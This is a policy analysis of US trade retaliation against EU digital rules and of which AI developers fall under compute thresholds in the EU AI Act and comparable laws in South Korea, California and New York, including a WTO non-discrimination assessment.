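### 2025: fines, a vague promise and a list of targets

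In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, Trump promised tariffs in response to foreign fines and rules that were "discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to transfer significant funds or intellectual property" away from American companies. On 23 April the Commission issued its first DMA fines. It fined Apple €500 million for limiting developers, and Meta €200 million for making users in Europe choose between paying for a subscription and letting the company use their data for advertising. Each fine was less than 0.2% of the company's annual revenue. The White House called the fines extortion but imposed no tariff in response.

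The EU and the United States then agreed a trade deal at Turnberry in Scotland. Their joint statement of August 2025 committed them to "address unjustified digital trade barriers". Disputes over the DMA in the talks had led to that line, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act*. The promise didn't name any law, and the word "unjustified" left each side free to interpret it. EU officials maintained that they had conceded nothing on the DMA. Within days Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that hindered American digital companies.

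In September the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion (about $3.5 billion) over its advertising business, and Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation in response (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). The fine came from an ordinary competition case with no size threshold, so fixing the DMA's thresholds would not have removed the whole complaint.

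On 24 November 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met EU trade ministers in Brussels. Lutnick offered lower duties on European steel and aluminium if the EU softened its digital rules, according to *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees* (Corlin, 2025). The American side complained that the thresholds were set so that "almost exclusively US companies are affected" (quoted in Eunews, 2025). Ribera called the offer blackmail.

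On 16 December USTR threatened European companies by name in a post on X. It accused the EU and some member states of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives" against American service providers. It then listed European service companies that did well in the United States, including the logistics group DHL, SAP, Spotify, the advertising group Publicis and Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* quotes USTR as saying that American law permits "fees or restrictions on foreign services", and cites an unnamed source who said that a Section 301 case was being prepared. USTR also said it would treat other countries with an "EU-style strategy" the same way, according to Fortune (2025).

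None of those five companies is a gatekeeper, so the United States would be punishing firms that had no part in the dispute, as it would with tariffs on handbags. Targeting services made the threat more pointed, because it could hurt technology companies that European governments want to help grow. It also brought an AI developer into a dispute about search engines and app stores, although the post wasn't about AI rules.

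### 2026: talks and the Google fine

In April 2026 the United States and the EU agreed to a "digital dialogue". Greer said the Americans were discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever", as quoted by Broadbent and colleagues. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, told reporters that the EU could give nothing "that concerns our legislation", according to Euronews (2026). Two days earlier the Commission had published its first review of the DMA, in which it judged the Act "fit for purpose" and proposed no changes.

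Šefčovič's answer left open how strictly the Commission would enforce the law, particularly against Google, which it had been investigating since March 2024. In June Küsters wrote, citing press reports, that officials had prepared a large fine but the commissioners had held it back because of American pressure. On 21 July, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported that 25 members of Congress had asked Trump to act against the EU's technology rules, including through trade investigations.

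On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million (about $1 billion) for favouring its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results in search, and for obstructing app developers who wanted to send customers to cheaper offers outside Google Play. Google had 60 days to change both practices or face further penalties, according to *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (Feng, 2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The fine was roughly 0.25% of Alphabet's annual revenue, or one fortieth of the maximum.

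Trump answered the next day with a post he called formal notice of an immediate trade investigation. He wrote that the EU "will pay a very big price" (Euronews, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*, 2026). He also cited past fines on Apple and other American companies (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Commission said it would talk to Washington to calm the dispute.

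### "Forced technology transfer"

On the day of the fine, Greer also objected to two other recent DMA decisions, on Google's Android and Search, in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). He called them "a de facto forced technology transfer" and intellectual property theft, and said they endangered users' privacy and security. He added that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire".

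Both decisions followed proceedings that the Commission opened in January 2026 to specify how Google must comply. One covered rival AI assistants' access to the Android features that Google's own assistant uses, and the other covered the data that Google must offer to competing search providers, such as what people search for and which results they click. The DMA lets Google charge a fair price for search data and requires it to anonymise personal data. Broadbent and colleagues doubt that anonymisation can protect people when a company hands over so much data every day.

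American trade officials have mostly used the phrase "forced technology transfer" about China, whose government they accused of making foreign firms hand technology to local partners as a condition of entering the market. The DMA is similar in that Google has to help its competitors if it wants to operate in Europe. But any qualifying search provider, including an American one, can ask for Google's search data, and Google doesn't have to hand over its source code.

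In September 2025 a federal judge in Washington ordered Google to share parts of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, which is similar to what the DMA requires. Google has appealed. The order came after a long trial in which the court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, whereas under the DMA the duty follows from designation as a gatekeeper. The American objection therefore has some force as a complaint about procedure, but less as a complaint about data sharing itself. A complaint about procedure would fit the "unreasonable" test in Section 301.

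### What followed by December 2026

Only USTR can start a Section 301 case, so a presidential post doesn't open one. USTR's formal steps were still pending on 27 July, according to TrendForce's *Google fined €890 million by the EU* (2026), and it appears not to have taken them by early December. Other evidence from the autumn also suggests that USTR had not opened a case, though none of it is conclusive. In October the administration was still using its existing steel tariffs as leverage. It warned that it would not lower them, or those on a range of other goods, unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a POLITICO report quoted by the digital rights campaigner Penfrat (2026). On 28 October the Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2026), whose members include Google and Apple, sent USTR its list of digital trade barriers for USTR's yearly report on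 trade barriers, not for a Section 301 case.

| EU decision | American response | New trade measure by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and Meta, €700m (DMA, April 2025) | White House called the fines extortion | None |
| Google, €2.95bn (competition law, September 2025) | Trump threatened a Section 301 case | None |
| X, €120m (online content law, December 2025) | Support for X in court | None |
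| Google, €890m (DMA, July 2026) | Trump announced a Section 301 case | None; USTR apparently had not opened the case |

The EU fined X under the Digital Services Act, its law on illegal content and transparency online. The US government decided to join X's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Washington therefore has a way to contest a fine without tariffs.

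European exporters faced new American duties in this period, but Washington gave reasons other than the DMA. The July duties concerned forced labour, and the November finding concerned factory overcapacity. The 16 economies that USTR (2026) investigated for overcapacity included Cambodia and Bangladesh, which have no law like the DMA. Separately, USTR has been examining whether the EU's carbon import tax harms American producers, according to Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*. On 1 December, Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026) reported that Trump was threatening new tariffs on EU goods, with duties on steel and aluminium as high as 50%. Attributing all these measures to the DMA would overstate its cost to European exporters.

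The United States imposed its steel duties on most countries, citing national security, so the DMA didn't cause them, but it may be prolonging them for the EU. It is unclear whether the EU would have got relief without the DMA. Britain kept a lower rate of 25% in 2025 despite having a digital services tax and its own digital markets law, which suggests that such rules don't by themselves rule out a discount.

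One can only guess why USTR has held back. It can't doubt that Section 301 covers digital rules, because its 2025 case against Brazil included them. A staff shortage is also a weak explanation, since USTR began charging duties only about four and a half months after opening 60 forced-labour cases. Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* noted that the new investigation would take months and that legal challenges to the latest tariffs had already begun. A threat may also be more effective while it is pending. A formal case would produce a record that European lawyers could attack, and retaliation would endanger a trade deal that both governments say they want to keep.

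Still, the contrast with France is striking. In 2019 USTR investigated a tax that France expected to raise €500 million a year, and proposed duties after about five months. Gatekeepers have had to comply with the DMA since March 2024, at a cost of about $200 million a year for each American gatekeeper, according to an industry estimate cited by Broadbent and colleagues. The Commission has also imposed €1.59 billion in fines.

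### Has the pressure weakened enforcement?

Küsters tested this with a database of official DMA documents that two universities maintain. He compared the months before and after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, starting in March 2024, when the duties began to apply, and ending in May 2026. The Commission published 18% more documents per month in the later period, but formal decisions fell 37%, from 1.34 to 0.85 a month.

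The monthly rates correspond to only about 14 decisions in the 10.5 months before the inauguration and 14 in the 16.5 months after it. If decisions came at random at a steady rate, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in four. The earlier period also included decisions on which companies were gatekeepers, and these become rarer once the Commission has named the main ones. Küsters writes that the figures are consistent with political pressure but don't prove it.

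Records of public workshops, where competitors and campaigners can question the gatekeepers' compliance, fell from twelve to four. Küsters considers this harder to explain as a normal stage in the life of a law. He also looked at ten questions about the DMA from members of the European Parliament. Until September 2025 the questions were about harm to European businesses and delayed products, but from November they were mostly about whether particular gatekeepers were complying. So members were pressing the Commission for stricter enforcement while Washington wanted less.

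The Commission has limited legal room to make concessions. It can decide which cases to take first and how many staff to assign, but Küsters argues that it can't lawfully refuse to enforce a confirmed breach for the sake of trade relations. EU courts can annul a decision taken mainly for a purpose outside the law. The claimant has to prove that purpose, though, and a delay leaves much less evidence than a decision.

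The Google case is the best evidence of delay. The Commission opened it in the same month as the Apple and Meta cases but took 28 months to finish it, compared with 13 months for the other two. If the reports of a postponed fine are right, American pressure may have gained Google about a year. The pressure didn't prevent the fine, which came during the digital dialogue, two days after the letter from Congress.

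## Which developers frontier AI thresholds catch

Unlike the DMA and the digital services taxes, which set thresholds for companies, the AI Act sets its threshold of 10^25 FLOP for the computation used to train a model. A start-up with a few hundred employees can cross that line while one of the world's largest companies stays below it. The developers above the threshold are therefore not the same group as the DMA's gatekeepers, although most are still American.

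### Two routes into the systemic-risk category

The Act's basic rules for model developers cover "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. A model can enter the much smaller group of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk in two ways.

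A model usually qualifies as a systemic risk under the EU AI Act by having "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Officials can test for these with benchmarks, but the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, it can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

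Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria for such a decision, including the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size and quality of the training data, and the model's types of input and output. The European Commission's *Recital 111* adds the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. One criterion in the annex resembles a test in the DMA: the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users there. A developer that trains a very capable model with little computing power may therefore still fall into the category.

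A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will cross it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The duty can therefore arise before training ends, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. With its notification, the developer can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Companies can contest a gatekeeper designation under the DMA in much the same way. The DMA also uses the word "exceptionally" and puts the burden of proof on the company. A plausible candidate for the AI exception is a model that used a great deal of compute in an inefficient training run and is well behind the best models.

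Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission included a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25.

### Calculating whether a model crosses the line

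For a standard language model, a common approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. For each token in the training data, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which takes two operations per parameter. Calculating how to adjust each parameter then takes about four more.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 line. Training one with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well over it. The second model has twice the parameters and a third more training tokens, so it takes about 2.7 times as much compute.

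The first developer could still cross the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) allow a 30% margin of error in compute estimates, and 30% more than 9 × 10^24 is about 1.2 × 10^25. The Act also counts cumulative compute, so further training after the main run adds to the total. If the developer uses another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the model to reason through problems, it crosses the threshold without adding any parameters.

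A model's advertised size is a poor guide to its training compute, because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. By the formula, a model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion work on any given token, needs about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. That is half as much as the first model above, which has a tenth as many parameters. Developers with little hardware have good reason to choose such designs, which also lower the compute counted under the AI Act.

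### What the developers above the line must do

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with systemic risk have four more duties, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces from the consolidated text:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
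- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

These risks include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers that publish a model's weights (its parameters) for anyone to download are exempt from some of the basic documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The National Law Review notes that the Digital Omnibus, an EU package that delayed other parts of the Act, left these duties on schedule. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first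 formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine for model developers is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7% cap that critics often quote instead, including Nagrath (2026) in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, applies to prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation and social scoring (Hannes Snellman, *CHAPTER XII*). A model developer can incur it only by also engaging in one of those practices.

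The difference matters for Nagrath's argument that a fine could far exceed what a company earns from AI. Nagrath's example is Microsoft, which has annual revenue of $281.7 billion, about $13 billion of it from AI. A 7% fine would be $19.7 billion, more than its AI revenue, while a 3% fine would be $8.5 billion, about two thirds of it. Nagrath notes that the $13 billion includes infrastructure, which the Act doesn't regulate, so even the 3% fine might exceed Microsoft's revenue from models alone. The objection is still reasonable at 3%, though much weaker.

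For developers with less than €500 million in annual turnover, the cap on fines is €15 million, because that is more than 3% of their turnover. A start-up with €50 million in turnover could be fined up to 30% of that.

### Company size and training compute

The research institute Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It reviewed Microsoft's releases and listed none of them. Apple and Amazon have no models on the list either. Of the seven gatekeepers under the EU's Digital Markets Act, only Alphabet, Meta and ByteDance appear, and nine of the twelve developers on the list aren't gatekeepers.

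The two measures diverge because training a model at this scale cost only tens of millions of dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. A start-up with good investors can afford that long before it has much revenue, as Mistral in France and Inflection in California did. A company that sells other developers' models can grow very large without training one at this scale. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, sell access through their cloud services to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, in which they have also invested.

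A developer can also control its training compute more easily than a company can control its size. It can stop a training run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay under a threshold of 10^25, whereas few companies would turn away customers to stay under a revenue threshold. A compute threshold is therefore easier to avoid, but also less useful for favouring particular firms, since any firm can choose whether to cross it. In practice, though, a developer that wants to compete with the best models has little choice but to do so.

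### The count by home country

Epoch's list has 33 models, the newest of them from mid-2025. Sorting them by the country in which the developer's parent company is based gives these totals:

| Home country | Developers above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^25 | Developers above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI) | 26 | 2 (Anthropic, xAI) |
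| China | 3 (ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu) | 4 | 0 |
| France | 1 (Mistral) | 2 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 (Aramco) | 1 | 0 |

The first column of this count is the figure Nagrath cited in September 2026, twelve developers, seven of them American and one European. American firms make up 58% of the developers but account for 79% of the models, and Nagrath puts their share of European chatbot traffic above 95%. The traffic figure is probably the closest to their share of the business at stake. Chinese firms, with 0.03% of that traffic, bear little of the cost even though they make up a quarter of the developers.

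The table also simplifies developers' nationality. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, is headquartered in London. Inflection counts as American, but Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024.

Being on this list also doesn't mean a company is regulated. The Act applies to models developers place on the EU market, and Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, may never offer its model there. Aramco still can't ignore the Act, because it may cover even models that a company never releases publicly, as Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, including most of those on the list, have until August 2027 to comply. This transition matters little for the big developers, because they have released newer models since.

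### How far the count rests on estimates

Most developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch labels nine of its 33 estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. It relies solely on the developer's announced figure for only one entry, Inflection-2. That figure is 1.0 × 10^25, and the Act covers only models above 10^25, so strictly Inflection-2 may not qualify.

When Epoch knows a model's parameter count and the amount of training data, it can use a calculation like the one above. Otherwise it often estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. Its researchers tested this method on several models whose compute was known, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Relying on the scores alone would have wrongly placed Alibaba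 above the threshold.

The status of Mistral, the only European developer on the list, is about as uncertain. Epoch puts its two models at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25. Both are low-precision estimates, and the larger one rests partly on benchmark scores. If both are too high by a factor of 2.2, neither model reaches the threshold and the list has no European developer. For six of the twelve developers, including Mistral, the largest estimate is below 3 × 10^25. Five of the other six are American. The list could also be missing models, since Epoch names 22 others that it can't rule out, including Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou.

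Most developers above the threshold are American under any plausible error, because OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each have at least one model well above it. The exact American share is much less certain, as is whether any European developer was above the threshold in mid-2025.

### What happens as compute grows

The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the largest runs outgrow a tenfold increase in the threshold in about 17 months. The first model above 10^25 FLOP was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. The first above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released 23 months later, at 4.6 × 10^26. That is 22 times as much compute, almost exactly the increase expected from fivefold annual growth.

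A fixed threshold first covers one or two leaders, then gradually takes in the developers behind them. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its cautious and aggressive scenarios for 2027 gave 10 and 80. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the EU's lower threshold within months.

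The projections don't sort future models by country, but past releases give some indication. Every model at the frontier of capability since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models trailing by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. If European developers follow later still, American developers should make up a smaller share of those caught by a fixed threshold over time. This will take a while, because the United States and China still account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute, according to Poleg's analysis of Epoch data up to August 2026.

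On the mid-2025 list, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would have exempted Mistral, Aramco and all three Chinese developers, leaving only two companies, both American. Two is probably an undercount, because Epoch gives no compute figure for models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the missing candidates are American too. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it, because the technology had moved on. A higher threshold could therefore be better safety policy but easier to attack as discrimination.

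### South Korea, California and New York

Three other jurisdictions have already set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves the number to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26 and adds two conditions, that the system uses the most advanced technology and that it could seriously and widely affect life, physical safety or basic rights. Developers of such systems must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Officials reportedly expected no model to meet all the conditions at first, even though Epoch had already estimated Grok-3 to be far above 10^26.

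The Korean law also places a duty only on foreign companies. An AI company without an address or office in South Korea must name a local representative if its worldwide revenue is at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million), its Korean revenue from AI services is at least 10 billion won, or its services have at least a million daily users in the country. None of these thresholds depends on training compute. The fine for failing to name a representative, or for ignoring an order to correct a breach, is at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised at least a year without fines. The EU similarly requires developers based outside it to appoint an authorised representative inside it before they sell a general-purpose model there, whatever their revenue.

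California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and uses both training compute and revenue as thresholds. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. It must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large" frontier developer. It must then also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its own models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the EU's maximum for a company with Microsoft's revenue would be over $8 billion.

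New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined large developers as those that had spent at least $100 million in total on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

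The revenue test protects start-ups, and it raises no trade issue in California and New York, where most of the large firms are American. The same test would raise one in Europe. Mistral's 2025 revenue was probably below $500 million, so a copy of California's rule would have exempted the one European developer on Epoch's list while still covering Google and OpenAI. The EU's compute test has no revenue exemption.

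Federal policy could still override both state laws. Trump signed an order against state AI regulation in December 2025, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a single federal approach, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*.

### The voluntary review in Washington

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that created a federal category of "covered frontier models" with no compute threshold. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), agencies had 60 days to design a classified benchmarking process, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, has the final say on which models qualify. The main concern is that new models can find and exploit software flaws much faster than defenders can fix them.

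Developers can ask whether a model in development qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They also work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing, and WilmerHale stresses that developers decide when to release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days of access. Trump pulled it on 21 May, apparently out of concern that it would slow American companies competing with China. Arnold & Porter point out that the signed order specifies no consequences for companies that don't take part, which leaves agencies room to create incentives for joining.

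| Rule | How a model or developer qualifies | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP unless rebutted, or Commission decision | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP plus tests of technology and risk | ₩30m (about $20,000) | In force since January 2026, with at least a year's grace on fines |
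| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500m revenue | $1m per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations and $500m revenue | $1m, then $3m | Applies from January 2027 |
| US executive order | NSA decision after classified benchmarks | None; voluntary | Signed June 2026 |

Because the benchmarks are classified, outsiders can't count the developers that the American order covers as they can count those above the 10^25 compute threshold. A capability test comes closer than training compute to what regulators worry about, since a model that is good at hacking would qualify even if it was trained with little compute. But a foreign developer would find the result much harder to predict or contest, and would have to show an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency to learn whether it qualifies.

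## Whether AI safety obligations amount to protectionism

Critics may call a rule protectionist because it costs foreign firms more than domestic ones, or because lawmakers wrote it to help domestic firms. Americans complain mainly about the AI Act's cost, and Europeans reply mainly by pointing to its purpose. WTO law considers both, while Section 301 comes close to letting the US Trade Representative act on cost alone.

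### The American complaint

Nagrath argues that American firms will bear a disproportionate share of the Act's costs because they supply most of the AI it regulates. The regulated AI includes general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, health care and policing. Palantir, an American company, sells police software in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, and one industry report on European health-care AI lists 20 leading firms, 13 of them American.

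The high-risk rules have no size threshold. A Danish start-up that sells hiring software has largely the same duties as Microsoft, so American firms carry more of the cost of these rules only because they sell more. Any rule has that effect in a market that foreign firms lead, as a food-safety rule does in a country that imports most of its food.

The rules for models with systemic risk apply only above a threshold, so it matters whether American models make up a larger share of the models above it than of the industry as a whole. Nagrath cites Stanford University's figures for foundation models (large models on which developers build other products) released in 2024. These can be compared with Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, one of which is Saudi.

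| Developer's home | Foundation models released in 2024 | Models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 (70%) | 26 (79%) |
| China | 14 (25%) | 4 (12%) |
| Europe | 3 (5%) | 2 (6%) |

The American share is higher above the threshold than in the industry as a whole, while China's share is lower and Europe's is not. If the threshold spared European developers, their share above it should be smaller than their share of the industry. The numbers are tiny, though, and the two counts cover different periods. If both of Mistral's models were really below the threshold, as Epoch's margin of error allows, the European share above it would be zero and the comparison would look much worse for the EU.

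The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research organisation that favours free markets, made a similar case to USTR for the agency's 2026 report on trade barriers. It uses an industry estimate that the Act will cost each large digital company an average of $15.2 million a year. Across at least 30 American companies, that comes to more than $450 million a year.

The $15.2 million is about 0.005% of Microsoft's annual revenue, but it would be about 5% for a developer with annual revenue of $300 million. Mistral's revenue is much closer to $300 million than to Microsoft's. ICLE acknowledges that large firms can absorb fixed costs more easily, but argues that these costs protect established European firms from American start-ups. The costs seem at least as likely to hurt European start-ups, because an American start-up can postpone selling in Europe, while a European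 one would have to give up its home market.

ICLE also counts revenue lost when Apple, Google and Meta delayed AI products in Europe. But Apple blamed the DMA for its delay in 2024, and Meta postponed its assistant after Ireland's privacy regulator objected, so those losses are weak evidence of the AI Act's cost.

Nagrath and ICLE object that the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover. ICLE argues that this favours European firms "of comparable size" that sell mainly in Europe. If size means total turnover, that is wrong, because firms with equal turnover face the same maximum fine. The objection is stronger for firms with equal European sales. Suppose two developers each earn €1 billion a year in Europe, and one also earns €99 billion elsewhere. At the 3% cap for model developers, the purely European firm risks a fine of up to €30 million, while the global firm risks up to €3 billion,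 three times its European sales.

The EU bases its maximum fines on worldwide turnover to deter large companies, since one with €100 billion in revenue would hardly notice a €30 million fine. It does the same in ordinary EU competition cases, in which European companies have paid large fines. Germany's Daimler paid about €1 billion in 2016 for its part in a truck cartel.

Nagrath's remaining argument is that Chinese developers sell so little in Europe that the Act costs them almost nothing, which leaves them more to spend on research and on winning customers in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Saving $15.2 million a year would make little difference to that competition, though the risk of a large fine might matter more. A Chinese developer with a comparable model and the same European sales as Google would have the same duties.

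Nagrath's own figures support a better version of this argument. Among German companies that use AI, 2% rely on DeepSeek, 1% on Alibaba's Qwen, and more than 76% on American models. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on Epoch's mid-2025 list, so the Chinese developers with German customers probably had no systemic-risk duties then. Anyone can also download many of their models and run them without the developer's help, so the Commission has less leverage over these developers than over Google or OpenAI, which have European offices and paying customers. The Commission could correct part of this imbalance by designating capable Chinese models below the threshold.

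ICLE also complains about technical standards. If a company follows the EU's "harmonised" standards, its high-risk system is legally presumed to comply. European standards bodies write these standards, and only Europe's national standards organisations have a vote, so a standard could favour methods that European developers already use. The National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC), in its *2026 National Trade Estimate (NTE) Comments* (2025), added that the standards might not match existing international ones, which would force companies to adapt to both. These are reasonable complaints about procedure, although American companies take part through their European subsidiaries. The EU has so far relied on a voluntary code of practice for model developers, which American developers took part in drafting.

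### Whether a model is a product or a service

WTO rules differ for goods and services, so a legal complaint would have to begin by classifying AI models. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers mandatory requirements for goods. AI inside a car or a robot is part of a good, and a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers looks like a service. *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* (Sekine, 2024) gives car navigation as a hard case, because a driver can buy it as an app or as a device. A model that customers download and run themselves is similarly hard to classify.

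The EU has taken some positions that treat AI as a service and others that treat it as a good. According to Sekine, it agrees with the countries that want to apply GATS to AI services even when customers can buy them as goods. But the AI Act borrows much of its structure from product-safety law, including the CE mark that high-risk systems must carry. In November 2021 the EU also notified its draft to the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade, which deals with goods. China used that committee in March 2022 to object to the draft's broad definition of AI and to regulators' access to source code, and later to the size of the penalties. The notified draft contained no rules for general-purpose models, so this exchange did not cover their compute threshold.

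The TBT agreement and GATS both require national treatment, but they consider a rule's purpose at different stages. Under Article 2.1 of the TBT agreement, a rule may hurt imports more than domestic goods if the harm comes entirely from a "legitimate regulatory distinction". Under Article XVII of GATS, judges first look only at the effect on competition. They consider purpose afterwards, as a defence under Article XIV, which lists exceptions such as public order and health. *Purpose in Non-Discrimination Obligations and Exceptions* (2016), a post on a trade-law blog, explains that the TBT agreement has no such list, so judges made room for purpose in the test itself. The post argues that they should do the same everywhere.

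If models are services, the EU would have to prove its defence. Article XVII applies only to sectors that a government has agreed to open, but the EU opened computer services in the 1990s with few limits.

### Which developers are "like"

The main GATS precedent on likeness is *Argentina–Financial Services* (2016). Argentina listed the countries it considered cooperative on tax information and applied eight tax and financial measures to service suppliers from countries not on the list. Panama complained. The WTO panel found that suppliers from listed and unlisted countries were alike because the difference in treatment was "due to origin".

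The WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, overturned that finding. A panel can presume likeness only if a rule separates suppliers exclusively by origin. Otherwise it has to examine whether the suppliers compete. Panama's complaint failed because the panel had skipped this step. Delimatsis and Hoekman (2017), in *National Tax Regulation, International Standards and the GATS*, interpret the ruling to mean that suppliers from countries that share tax information may differ from those from countries that don't.

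The 10^25 threshold does not separate developers by origin, so the United States would have to show that developers above and below it compete for the same customers. That shouldn't be difficult, since a German company choosing an AI assistant for its staff compares price and quality, and probably doesn't know how much compute was used to train each model. The EU could reply that the strongest models do things the others can't, but it would have to show that customers wouldn't switch to weaker ones.

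The rest of the ruling is less helpful to the EU. The panel in the Argentine case had excused some of the measures because they were meant to create a level playing field, but the Appellate Body rejected that reasoning. A measure that changes the conditions of competition to the disadvantage of like foreign suppliers gives them less favourable treatment, whatever its aim. So the EU couldn't defend its threshold at this stage by arguing that it reflects danger.

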